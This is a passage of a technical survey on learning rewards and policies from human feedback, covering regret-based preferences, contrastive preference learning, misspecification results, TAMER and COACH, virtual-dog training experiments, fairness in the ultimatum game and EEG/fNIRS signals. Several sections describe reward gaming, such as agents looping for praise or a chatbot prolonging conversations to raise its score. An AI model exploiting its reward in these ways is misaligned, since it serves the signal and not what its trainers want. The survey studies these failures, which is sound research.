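In most chatbot training, raters compare whole answers to the same prompt, so each segment is a single step. Developers then train the model to give answers with high scores, without adding the scores of later turns in the conversation. If the score is a reward, ignoring later turns amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox and colleagues object that developers don't explain this choice, even though a conversation has many turns and reward is meant to be summed over all of them. Developers can't infer the right discount factor from the labels either, because with one-step segments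 the learner fits the same reward function whatever the discount factor.

If the score is an advantage, no such assumption is needed. The best answer is the one with the highest advantage, and its consequences for later turns are already part of the score. The code is the same under both readings. (Developers often treat the writing of a single answer as a series of choices, one word or part of a word at a time. This doesn't affect the argument, because the user replies only after the whole answer.)

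Raters may have to judge replies differently under the two readings. Suppose a user wants a travel plan but gives no dates, and the model can either guess or ask. If raters score only what the reply delivers, a model that maximises the score of each reply separately will learn to guess. If they judge which reply is the better move in the conversation, asking can score higher. The distinction would also matter if developers trained on the total score of a conversation. If the scores were advantages with a positive constant added, a chatbot could raise its total by prolonging the conversation, like the agent that goes back and forth in the grid.

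### Learning a policy without a reward

A learner that expects regret labels can skip the reward function altogether. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, assume that the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied, with a weight of α. Under that assumption, there is an exact link between the optimal advantage and the probability π* with which the best policy chooses each action:

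A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

They substitute the right-hand side for the advantage in the regret formula. A segment's score is then α times the sum of the log probabilities that the policy assigns to its actions, with later steps discounted if the task requires it. Training adjusts the policy until the scores match the labels. For example, suppose α is 1 and the policy moves towards the goal 90% of the time and away from it 10% of the time. Given two one-step segments that start in the same cell, one moving towards the goal and one away, the formula predicts that a rater will pick the move towards the goal with a probability of 90%. If raters pick it more often than that, training raises the policy's probability of moving towards the goal.

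This removes the problem of the constant, because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1, and adding 1.5 to every log probability would multiply them all by about 4.5. Hejna and colleagues prove that unlimited labels from raters who follow the regret model, with some random error, lead to the best policy. With limited labels, many policies fit equally well, and some favour actions that appear in no clip. The researchers therefore give rejected clips less weight, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

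They tested contrastive preference learning on six simulated robot-arm tasks. The main baseline learned a reward function by assuming that preferences came from partial return, then trained a policy on it. Because the labels came from regret, the baseline was in effect using an approximate advantage as reward, the situation Knox and colleagues had analysed. When the robot received exact positions and each segment appeared in only one comparison, contrastive preference learning did best on five of the six tasks. With camera images and the same kind of labels, the two methods performed about equally well on most tasks. But contrastive preference learning was simpler, using 2.1 million parameters to the baseline's 9.6 million, and it trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5.

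A program had computed those labels from regret, so they suited the new method's assumption. With a few hundred human labels, the method scored higher than its rival on one dataset from a simulated hopping robot (109.1 to 88.6) but lower on one from a walking robot (48.3 to 71.6). Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking-robot labels did not follow regret, because a single person had produced them using rules planned in advance. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, but it is plausible. If it is right, wrongly assuming regret can also greatly reduce performance.

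Direct preference optimisation, which trains language models without a separate reward model, is the special case in which both segments are one step long and start in the same state. More recently, *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* derived a similar direct update for language models from regret.

### Which errors change the best policy

No formula will describe raters exactly, so it matters whether a small error in the formula causes a small or a large error in the learned reward. Most of the theory concerns *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from a person's actions instead of their ratings. The same concern applies to learning from ratings, because both methods infer what people want from what they do by assuming how the two are linked.

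*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) distinguishes errors that preserve the best policies from errors that preserve the ranking of all policies. The full ranking matters because a trained agent rarely reaches the best policy, and the ranking determines which suboptimal policies it prefers. The table combines the paper's results with the cases above.

| Error | Best policy | Ranking of all policies |
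|---|---|---|
| Misjudging how random the person's choices are | Same | Same |
| Using the exact advantage as reward in the same environment | Same | Same |
| Adding a constant per step when all episodes are equally long | Same | Same |
| Adding a constant per step when episodes can end early | Can change | Can change |
| Wrong pattern of mistakes, but the person still chooses the best actions most often | Same | Can change |
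| Wrong discount factor | Can change | Can change |
| Wrong belief about where actions lead | Can change | Can change |

The rows about the person's randomness and mistakes apply to a learner that assumes *Boltzmann rationality*, meaning that people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability, the same idea as in the logistic formula for comparisons. Skalse and Abate show that if a learner instead assumes perfect behaviour, any departure from that assumption can make it pick the wrong policy as best.

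Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can, in the worst case, produce a squared error in the inferred reward of more than half the maximum. Their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Under further assumptions, they prove that the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. The main assumption is roughly that raising the reward for chocolate never makes a person who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla, but they found a simple navigation task that violates it.

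They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers made the assumed model more like these players, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a tiny error in the discount factor can make the learned reward almost unrelated to the true one. Suppose a person discounts by 0.98 per step and the learner assumes 0.99. If Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state, adding 0.99 × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward has no effect on behaviour under the learner's assumption, so the learner can't rule it out from the data. Under the person's own discount factor, it leaves an extra reward of 0.01 ×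 Φ(next state). If Φ is 1,000 in some state, that is 10 points for entering it, which would far outweigh ordinary rewards of about 1. They prove a similar result for errors about where actions lead.

The disagreement comes largely from how much freedom the learner has. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which excludes the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate exploit. In their experiments, the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the learner couldn't introduce a large Φ. The reward models in RLHF are neural networks, which have far more freedom. But training may favour simple functions over bizarre ones, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their results. Their theorems show that a nearly correct model of the person guarantees little by itself, but not how often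 the worst case occurs.

Simulations suggest that ordinary mistakes can do a lot of harm. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality damaged the inferred reward much more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead, so they headed for a nearby reward and missed a larger one further away. The learner concluded that the nearby reward was almost as valuable as the larger one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines mistakes about which options a person had. A robot that doesn't realise a shopper couldn't assess the cheaper product will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the worst cases, the robot's estimate moves towards the opposite of the true reward. The harm varies with the type of mistake, so a designer who can't avoid mistakes may be able to choose a less harmful one.

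Recent work extends this theory to comparisons. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies tasks where the learner must estimate a hidden state. With suitable settings, the resulting reward bias shrinks with the square root of the error in those estimates, so reducing the error to a quarter halves the bias. Dandekar and colleagues give an upper bound on the return an agent can lose when a rater is wrong about its abilities. In their example, a risky move leads to a state where the agent can win or lose. The rater should prefer that move to a safe one only if the trained agent will choose the winning action more than half the time.

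A small error in the learned reward can grow once an agent optimises it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the learned reward as a mixture of what people truly find acceptable and an irrelevant feature that happened to be correlated with it in the training labels. Optimisation favours outputs with more of either. If the two are no longer correlated when people use the system, training can lower the share of outputs that people accept, even though the reward model predicted the original labels well.

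## Praise and criticism given to teach a learning agent

The labels discussed so far come mostly from people looking back at finished clips. People can also train an agent live by pressing a "good" or "bad" button while it acts, which researchers call *evaluative feedback*. A live trainer wants to change what the agent does next, a motive that a rater of old clips may lack. If the robot arm usually carries its block straight over the coffee and one day swings slightly wide, the owner may praise it even though the new route still passes too close to the cup. The praise encourages the arm to keep moving in that direction, but it is weak evidence of whether the owner likes the route.

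A training program can treat praise and criticism as a reward, as a judgement of the action's value, or as a judgement of whether the action improves on the agent's current behaviour. TAMER (training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement) uses the second interpretation, and COACH (convergent actor-critic by humans) uses the third.

### A dog that never goes indoors

Treating feedback as reward is the simplest option, because any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then use it. This approach sometimes works. Zhang and colleagues describe an algorithm that learned useful behaviour from human rewards of +0.5 and −0.5, though it did worse when the trainer was less consistent.

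Praising an agent for the right steps can teach it not to finish its task. Suppose an owner gives a dog a biscuit for every step along the path towards the house and ignores steps in the other direction. A dog that wants as many biscuits as possible should walk back and forth along the path forever. A loop like this, which brings the agent back to where it started with a positive total reward, is called a *positive reward cycle*. Agents trained on a learned advantage function can get stuck in the same way, but the cause there is an arbitrary constant in the estimate, not the trainer's praise.

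Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), used these loops to find out what people mean by their feedback. A virtual dog started in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the house in the top right by going up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles were garden. A dog that goes up, up, right, down, down and left is back at the start. If its owner praises every correct step, including the step out of the garden, and scolds every step that ends in the garden, the dog receives four praises and two scoldings along the way.

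In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 different dogs take a single step. They responded on a slider scored from −1 to +1, which ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats. On average, their responses to the steps of the six-step loop added up to +1.20. The researchers also asked whether a dog would accept two scoldings in exchange for four praises, and 35 of the 39 said it would. By their own judgements of this kind, 36 people had created at least one loop that a dog would find worthwhile. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an early report on the same data, reports only one participant whose feedback followed the pattern that would suit a reward-maximising dog.

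Whether the feedback was physical or verbal made little difference. Ho and colleagues gave 40 people a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 a purely verbal one. In the physical group, 36 people created such loops, compared with 35 in the verbal group.

People might correct the problem once they saw a dog exploiting it, so the researchers ran three more experiments, with 180 people in each, in which the learner responded to the feedback. Some participants trained algorithms that maximised reward, while others trained algorithms that treated each response as a clue to the behaviour the teacher wanted. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but people were much better at getting the second kind to go into the house. The reward-maximising algorithms tended to circle for praise, and participants did not reduce their rewards when this happened. The results were similar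 when the learner was a preschool child walking to the bathroom. A simulated teacher who gave a large reward for entering the house and punished detours succeeded with every algorithm, which showed that the task could be taught.

This is strong evidence that people's feedback does not work as reward. Ho and colleagues also conclude that people use it to communicate which actions are correct, but the evidence for that is less direct. Someone who meant to set up incentives and failed to foresee the loop would give the same responses, and the researchers acknowledge that even people who understand reinforcement learning often make this mistake. Participants kept praising a dog as it circled, which suggests more than an oversight, but they had only ten short rounds to work out what was wrong. *Punishment*, from a separate line of research, also supports the view that feedback is communication.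 It found that people expect a punishment that causes no loss to work as well as one that does, provided it communicates the message.

Even as communication, the feedback had more than one meaning. In the first experiment, 15 people rewarded correct actions and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 praised almost any step onto a path tile, including steps away from the house. Eleven of these 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task, so most had understood the goal. They may have been teaching the agent to stay on the path first and leaving the rest for later.

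### TAMER and the fixed verdict

One way to prevent loops is to stop the agent from adding up feedback. Knox and Stone's TAMER does this by assuming that the trainer has already taken the future into account. It learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the feedback H a person would give for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction in its current state. In the simplest version, with a separate estimate for every state and action, each piece of feedback changes the estimate like this:

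Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α × [H − Ĥ(s, a)]

The learning rate α controls the size of the correction. If it is 0.5 and the estimate starts at 0, one response of +1 raises the estimate to 0.5 and another raises it to 0.75. The agent never chooses an action for the sake of praise it could earn later, so walking back and forth has no special appeal. (It would still struggle with a trainer who praises every step on the path, since both directions would get the same score.)

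MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) report in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that live feedback also usually arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so feedback could refer to any of about 18 decisions. TAMER divides the feedback among recent decisions according to how likely each is to be the one the trainer meant. On this robot, it divided the feedback evenly among all decisions made between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier.

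TAMER's main weakness is its assumption that the same action in the same state always gets the same feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case in which this assumption led a robot to abandon a correct action after being praised for it. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball, and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which added up to a large signal, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. The trainer meant the reward to confirm that staying was still right, but it was smaller than the feedback TAMER had learned to predict for staying, so the estimate for staying fell below the one for driving.

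### The same step after different histories

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's verdicts are fixed by asking online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

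Each participant then trained the dog for three rounds, using a slider from −50 to 50 to give feedback after every step. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the alright route, whatever it had done before. The researchers compared the feedback for the first step of that round, when all participants were judging the same action in the same place.

The average was 9.8 for dogs with a bad history, −18.3 for dogs with an alright history and −10.8 for dogs with a good one. The bad-history group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. So people praised a step when it was an improvement and criticised the same step when it wasn't. Opinions varied a good deal. In the bad-history group, some people still punished the dog, which pulled the mean far below the median of 24.

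Feedback that depends on how the agent has been behaving is called *policy-dependent*. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that it resembles the advantage of the action over the agent's current policy. (The regret model also uses advantages, but measures them against the best possible policy, so the agent's history makes no difference.) To see what this predicts, suppose the first step commits the dog to one of three routes, and these are worth 2, 6 and 9 to the owner. The advantage of each is its value minus the value of the route the dog usually takes:

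| Dog's usual route | Through the green (worth 2) | Long way (worth 6) | Shortest way (worth 9) | Average rating people gave the long way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the green | 0 | +4 | +7 | 9.8 |
| Long way | −4 | 0 | +3 | −18.3 |
| Shortest way | −7 | −3 | 0 | −10.8 |

An owner praises a bad dog for taking the long way and criticises a good dog for it, although the long way is worth 6 to the owner in both cases. The feedback changes gradually as the dog improves. When the dog takes the long way half the time and crosses the green the other half, its current behaviour is worth 4, and the advantage of the long way has fallen from +4 to +2.

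When an agent learns from such feedback, praise for an action should therefore fade as the agent adopts it. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this is useful because the trainer can stop responding to behaviour that needs no more work. It also lets the trainer lead the agent through a series of improvements, praising each one until the agent is ready for the next.

The measurements only partly fit this theory. A dog that has always taken the long way neither improves nor gets worse by taking it again, so its advantage is 0, yet people gave it the lowest average rating. They may have been punishing the dog for failing to improve, or judging it against the shortest route. Praise also fades less than the theory predicts. In one of the experiments by Ho and colleagues, 41 people trained a dog that seemed to improve and then performed perfectly for seven consecutive days. Rewards for correct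 steps fell steadily but were still clearly positive on the following day, when the advantage of those steps would have been 0. People's feedback seems to reflect both whether an action was right and whether it was better than usual.

Side-by-side comparisons may avoid much of this problem. In every row of the table, the long way scores 4 points more than crossing the green. Someone who saw both routes from the same starting point would make the same choice whatever the dog had done before, because the baseline cancels out. The baseline still affects ratings of one action at a time, and it may affect comparisons if the two clips start in different situations.

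### How COACH learns from improvement

COACH adapts a standard kind of reinforcement learning program with two parts. An *actor* chooses actions, and a *critic* estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. On average, the critic's estimate equals the advantage. If human feedback is also roughly an advantage, a person can replace the critic. The update rule is:

change in θ = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

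Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy π, and f is the feedback. The last term is the direction to move those numbers to make the action more likely. Praise moves them in that direction, and criticism moves them the opposite way. Suppose the arm on the desk is equally likely to go up or right, and α is 1. In a simple policy with one adjustable number per move, a +1 for going up raises its probability from 50% to 73%, and a second +1 raises it to 82%. Any praise, however small, makes the action more likely, so COACH doesn't unlearn in the way TAMER does.

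To allow for reaction time, COACH applies feedback to the action taken d steps earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues set d to 6 for their robot, which is about 0.2 seconds. COACH also keeps an *eligibility trace*, a running record of recent actions in which older ones count for less:

e ← λe + ∇ log π(a | s), using the state and action from d steps ago

The change in θ is then α × f × e, so one press can affect a series of actions. For feedback of +1 and −1, the researchers used λ = 0.95, which halves an action's share of the credit about every half second. For a special reward of +4, they used λ = 0.9999, which lengthens the halving time to nearly four minutes, so the trainer could reward everything the robot had done to get somewhere.

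One of the researchers behind COACH used it to teach a robot five behaviours, such as following a ball or hiding from it, each in less than two minutes. To teach the robot to go to a cylinder, the researcher borrowed a method from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball, then the researcher used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave feedback of +4 when it arrived. Afterwards it went to the cylinder without the ball. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined several steps, and it often needed reminders of what it had already learned. The researcher was the only trainer and used the strategies that COACH was built to support, so the comparison doesn't show how either method would do with the general public.

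COACH is mathematically guaranteed to converge to a policy that no small change would improve, provided the feedback equals the advantage over the current policy. To give exactly that feedback, a trainer would have to know the agent's policy, but in practice they have to infer it by watching the agent. People do this fairly well. Ho and colleagues asked 37 participants to rate a dog's ability after each day of training, and the ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with the dog's true ability. Participants were much less accurate when rating how much the dog had improved since the day before, with a correlation of 0.44.

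### Guarantees for other kinds of trainer

A developer can't know in advance which kind of feedback a trainer will give. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) examines COACH with three kinds a trainer might give: the true reward for each step, the action's advantage over current behaviour, or *policy feedback*, which is 1 if the action matches the behaviour the trainer has in mind and 0 if it doesn't.

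The original COACH can go wrong with reward and policy feedback because it ignores the discount factor. In an example from the paper, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately. If the later reward counts for half, left is worth 9, so right is better. COACH acts as though both rewards count in full, for a total of 14, and goes left.

Shah and colleagues propose a variant called E-COACH. It multiplies each update by the discount factor raised to the number of steps so far, and it keeps a trace of the whole episode that doesn't fade. They prove that it converges with all three kinds of feedback:

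- With reward feedback, each reward also strengthens the actions that came before it. Every action therefore gets credit for what followed, which is what ordinary reinforcement learning needs.
- With advantage feedback, an action also gets credit for the advantages of later actions. Under the current policy these average out to 0, so only the action's own advantage affects the result.
- With policy feedback, the agent collects the most points by matching the trainer's intended behaviour at every step.

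The argument about policy feedback assumes that the task never ends. If the task ends at a goal, the positive reward cycle returns. For example, a dog one step from the house earns 1 by going in, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it earns about 50 in total by stepping back and forth forever for rewards of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The proof also assumes that E-COACH comes close to the best policy for the feedback it receives, whereas the general result shows only that it reaches a local optimum or another point where the updates stop. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, E-COACH did well with all three kinds of feedback, so these gaps may not always matter in practice.

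TAMER did badly in the same simulations when the feedback was one-step reward, because it always chooses the action with the largest immediate value. It also had difficulty with advantage feedback, although Shah and colleagues note that it did well in other experiments. The failure with one-step reward may not matter much when people do the training, because the dog experiments suggest that they rarely give such feedback.

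None of these guarantees covers a trainer who mixes several kinds of feedback or changes strategy partway through, and real trainers vary. In research that Zhang and colleagues describe, some people mainly rewarded correct actions, others mainly punished mistakes and others hardly responded at all. Experience of training pets affected which strategy people used. Silence can also carry information. In another study they describe, researchers told trainers that the agent would take silence as approval or as disapproval, and found that the agent had to interpret silence the way the trainers had been told it would.

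Other training methods also rely on simple assumptions about trainers. *Advise*, another method in the survey, assumes that each "right" or "wrong" from a trainer is correct with a fixed probability C. If an action has received Δ more "rights" than "wrongs", the probability that it is good is:

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, three "rights" and one "wrong" give a 94% probability that the action is right. This calculation allows for mistaken labels, but it counts praise given to a struggling beginner as permanent evidence for the action.

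*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduces Deep COACH, a method for neural networks that has a related problem. Deep COACH learned tasks in the video game Minecraft from screen images and 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. To get more out of each response, it stores short stretches of play that end in feedback and trains on them repeatedly. It adjusts for how much more or less likely each action has become since it was taken, but it reuses the feedback unchanged. Feedback that commented on improvement may therefore be out of date, because a trainer who once praised the agent for taking the long way round may now want it to stop. Deep COACH also reduces every response to −1, 0 or 1, so the feedback indicates only the direction of the change. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future methods could try to infer which kind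 of feedback a trainer is giving and adapt to it during learning.

### Turning down money to teach fairness

People may also change their choices if they know an AI will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject offers they consider unfair, even though rejecting any offer above zero means giving up money.

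In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 proposed splits of $10, in which their own share ranged from $1 to $6. Half the proposals supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 of the participants that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session. These participants rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the control group did, but the two groups responded similarly to offers of $4 or more. The supposed source of the proposal made no significant difference.

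Participants gave up very little money by rejecting unfair offers. They received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents, and less than one cent on average. They could also hope to gain from a fairer AI in the later session, where the bonus would be 15%. A second experiment addressed this possibility by including a group who trained an AI that only other people would meet. This group also rejected more unfair offers, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation.

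Treiman and colleagues conclude that what people do while training an AI doesn't necessarily match their ordinary preferences. This is true of their preferences about the money. If someone who would normally accept $2 rejects it during training, the rejection misrepresents whether they prefer $2 to nothing. But they may have been expressing a view about how an AI should divide money. If the goal is to learn what people want from the agent, rejection is the better label, because accepting $2 would have taught the AI that stingy offers work.

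The right label therefore depends on what the AI will do. An AI that will make offers should learn from the rejections, but one that will accept or reject offers for the participant would learn from them to turn down money the participant would have taken. In the first experiment, the researchers did not tell participants what the training would involve, so participants had to guess what their choices would teach. A wrong guess could produce a label that fits neither their own interests nor their wishes for the AI.

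The owner of the virtual dog, by contrast, wants it to take the shortest route and praises the long one only as a step towards that. The praise sincerely expresses how the owner wants the dog to change, but a program that treats it as a description of the owner's ideal will learn the wrong route. People may also teach an agent for less benign reasons than promoting fairness. Treiman and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter conversations in 2016. Users deliberately taught it to be offensive, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

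*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports a larger set of five studies, in which people again changed their choices to teach an AI fairness, whether or not they could benefit. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU, the researchers' university. This time the researchers invited participants back to play again and told them their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers.

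Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit that departs from how people would normally act. If so, a person's labels can still differ from what they want after their reason for changing them has gone. The participants may instead have come to care more about fairness, or have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices. If their values did change, the later rejections were sincere, but training the agent had altered the preference that the labels were supposed to measure.

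## Brain signals labelled by how optimal the agent was

People who train an agent by pressing buttons can choose what to express, and they often use that choice to teach. They have less control over their brain activity. Someone who sees a robot drop a cup reacts within a fraction of a second, before deciding what the robot should learn from it. Researchers hope to use such reactions as feedback because collecting them doesn't interrupt the person or require speech or movement. But a computer first has to learn which patterns of brain activity indicate approval and which indicate disapproval. Most studies label the examples it learns from by how well the agent was doing, which may differ from what the person thought of it.

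### What the sensors pick up

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp with electrodes. It tracks changes millisecond by millisecond but can't locate their source precisely. An *error-related potential* is a brief EEG response to a mistake. When someone sees a machine make a mistake, the voltage over the front and middle of the head dips after about 250 milliseconds and rises again at about 320. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews more than a decade of work on these responses. It reports that a program can detect one from a single event, often with about 80% accuracy, and that a program calibrated once still works months later. The response is weaker in people who are only watching a device than in people who are controlling it.

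If mistakes are rare, most of the alarms from a program with 80% accuracy can be false. Suppose a robot makes 10 mistakes in 100 moves, and the program correctly classifies 80% of the mistakes and 80% of the correct moves. It catches 8 mistakes but also raises 18 false alarms, so only 31% of its alarms are real. When the program detects no response, some researchers treat this as no feedback and others treat it as approval, as Poole and Lee (2021) note in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*.

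Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light into the head and uses the light that returns to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Researchers often place the sensors on the forehead, over the prefrontal cortex, to track mental workload and attention. fNIRS tolerates movement better than EEG, but blood flow responds slowly, so the signal lags behind events by about five to seven seconds.

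Either device records a series of numbers with no evaluation attached. A *decoder* is a model that learns to predict a label from such a recording, using examples that pair a stretch of brain activity with a label such as "error" or "no error". If the experimenter assigns these labels by whether a robot missed its target, the decoder learns to recognise whatever brain activity tends to accompany a miss. That activity could reflect annoyance, but it could also reflect surprise or the effort of following a sudden movement.

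### Surprise, error or dislike

Mistakes are usually both unexpected and unwelcome, so it is hard to know which of the two causes an error potential. Making mistakes common helps to separate them. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe two experiments in which the machine was wrong 40% and 50% of the time. The error potentials were smaller but persisted, so they can't be only a response to rare events. The reviewers concluded that the meaning of the event seems to matter more than its rarity.

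Common events can still surprise people who have another reason to expect something different. Albrecht and Bellebaum (2020), in *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions*, studied this with a shell game. Participants watched a player try to follow a ball hidden under one of two moving shells, but could always see the ball themselves. In some rounds they saw a trick that the player had supposedly missed, so they expected the player to choose the wrong shell. In an earlier version of the game, the brain response in these rounds was larger when the player chose the right shell than the wrong one.

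This could be a response to surprise or to a mistake, since a tricked player who picks the right shell has made a mistake from the player's own point of view. To separate the two explanations, Albrecht and Bellebaum added rounds in which the shells moved more than three times as fast. The player would have to guess more often in these rounds, so observers should have weaker expectations, but the same choices would still count as mistakes. A difference between fast and slow rounds would therefore be evidence for surprise. *Slip or fallacy?*, from the same laboratory, cites this study in concluding that expectation may completely account for the apparent difference between observed errors and correct actions.

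If that is right, the signal shows how far behaviour departed from what the person expected, but not whether the change was welcome. For example, the virtual dog's routes were worth 2, 6 and 9 to its owner. If the dog usually takes the worst route, switching to the best is an improvement of 7, while the opposite switch is a loss of 7. A trainer would praise the first change and criticise the second, but a pure surprise signal would be equally large for both.

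Similarly, after watching the arm fly over the coffee fifty times, the owner of the desk might stop producing error potentials but still dislike it. The first time the arm went round the coffee, the owner might be pleasantly surprised and produce a strong error potential. An agent trained to avoid error potentials would learn to be predictable, which is useful for some purposes. *Learning From the Slips of Others* suggests using error signals to warn when an operator's understanding of an automated system no longer matches what the system is doing. It also describes an experiment in which people watched a robot reach for one of two targets, and the robot could switch targets mid-reach when a program detected an error potential.

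Some researchers have looked for signals of approval. Poole and Lee report that Wirth and colleagues used the P300, a positive wave about 300 milliseconds after an event, to distinguish a simulated robot moving towards its goal from one reaching it. But the P300 is also associated with surprise and attention, and nobody has yet established whether it can be used as praise in other tasks.

### Training on recordings of another robot

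Two EEG studies from Korea University in 2025 used error potentials to train a simulated robot arm. In the first, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025), the arm had to pick up a can and carry it to a goal past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. The EEG data came from an earlier experiment in which 12 people watched a robot that sometimes made mistakes. Each two-second recording was labelled "error" or "no error", depending on whether that robot had erred.

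A decoder estimated the probability p that an EEG recording contained an error potential. The arm's reward combined 1 − p with rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions. The researchers compared this with training on the task rewards and penalties alone, and with training that added a hand-written reward for staying close to a good path. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time with the EEG reward, 0% with the task rewards and penalties alone, and 54% with the hand-written reward.

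In the second study, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) used the same recordings but changed the reward to 0.5 − p, so that a likely error reduced the arm's reward. They multiplied this value by a weight before adding it to the task reward.

| Weight on the EEG reward | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 2.54 |
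| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

A moderate weight helped, but a high one hurt, possibly by making the arm too cautious. The success rates varied a lot, with standard deviations of 32 to 45 percentage points. The best weight is also uncertain, because the first study got its best results with 0.7, the highest weight it tried.

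A more basic problem with treating these results as learning from human evaluation is that the 12 people had never seen the simulated arm, so their brain activity couldn't have been a reaction to it. The researchers fed the brain recordings to the decoder one after another while the arm practised, but neither paper explains how they matched each recording to what the arm had just done. If a program chose error recordings whenever the arm broke some rule, the judgement came from the rule. If it ignored the arm's behaviour when choosing, the recordings contained no information about that behaviour, and any benefit must have come from something else, such as a change in how the arm explored.

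The researchers also didn't measure whether people liked the results. In the first study, Kim and colleagues argue that people usually prefer a robot to keep its distance from obstacles, and that the EEG-trained arm took longer paths because it followed such preferences. But the arm trained on task rewards alone took equally inefficient paths. The researchers also scored all the arms partly on how closely they followed a path chosen in advance.

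### Spoiling an agent's behaviour on purpose

Santaniello and colleagues at Tufts University avoided the mismatch by recording people's brain activity while they watched or controlled the agent itself. They recruited 25 people aged 19 to 27 and measured their prefrontal activity with an fNIRS headband. The three tasks were moving a cube with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft in Lunar Lander, and steering a bird between pipes in Flappy Bird. In the *passive* version of each task, participants watched an agent and reflected on its performance. In the *active* version, they controlled it. Each person did three or four of the six combinations of task and version, for two to five minutes each.

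In the passive version, the researchers deliberately made the agent fail. It began each attempt with a near-optimal policy, but might then switch to worse behaviour until the attempt ended. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), an early report on the data, gives the probability of switching as about 0.3.

In the two games, the program moved the probability of the best action to the least likely one. For example, probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% for three actions became 0%, 20% and 80%. For the robot arm's "suboptimal" behaviour, the program gave the arm a different goal, so it moved smoothly and quickly to the wrong place. For "worst-case" behaviour, the program randomly changed the positions of the arm's joints, so it moved abruptly and sometimes dropped or threw the cube.

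The moment when the behaviour changed is the *point of failure*. Every later action in the attempt got a bad label, even if the action itself was reasonable. The researchers used two sets of categories, one with optimal and suboptimal, and another that added worst-case.

They also gave each action a continuous score, using ten near-optimal policies. For the robot arm, this was the average straight-line distance between the chosen action a and the action each policy π_k would have taken in the same state s:

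E = (1/10) × Σ ‖π_k(s) − a‖

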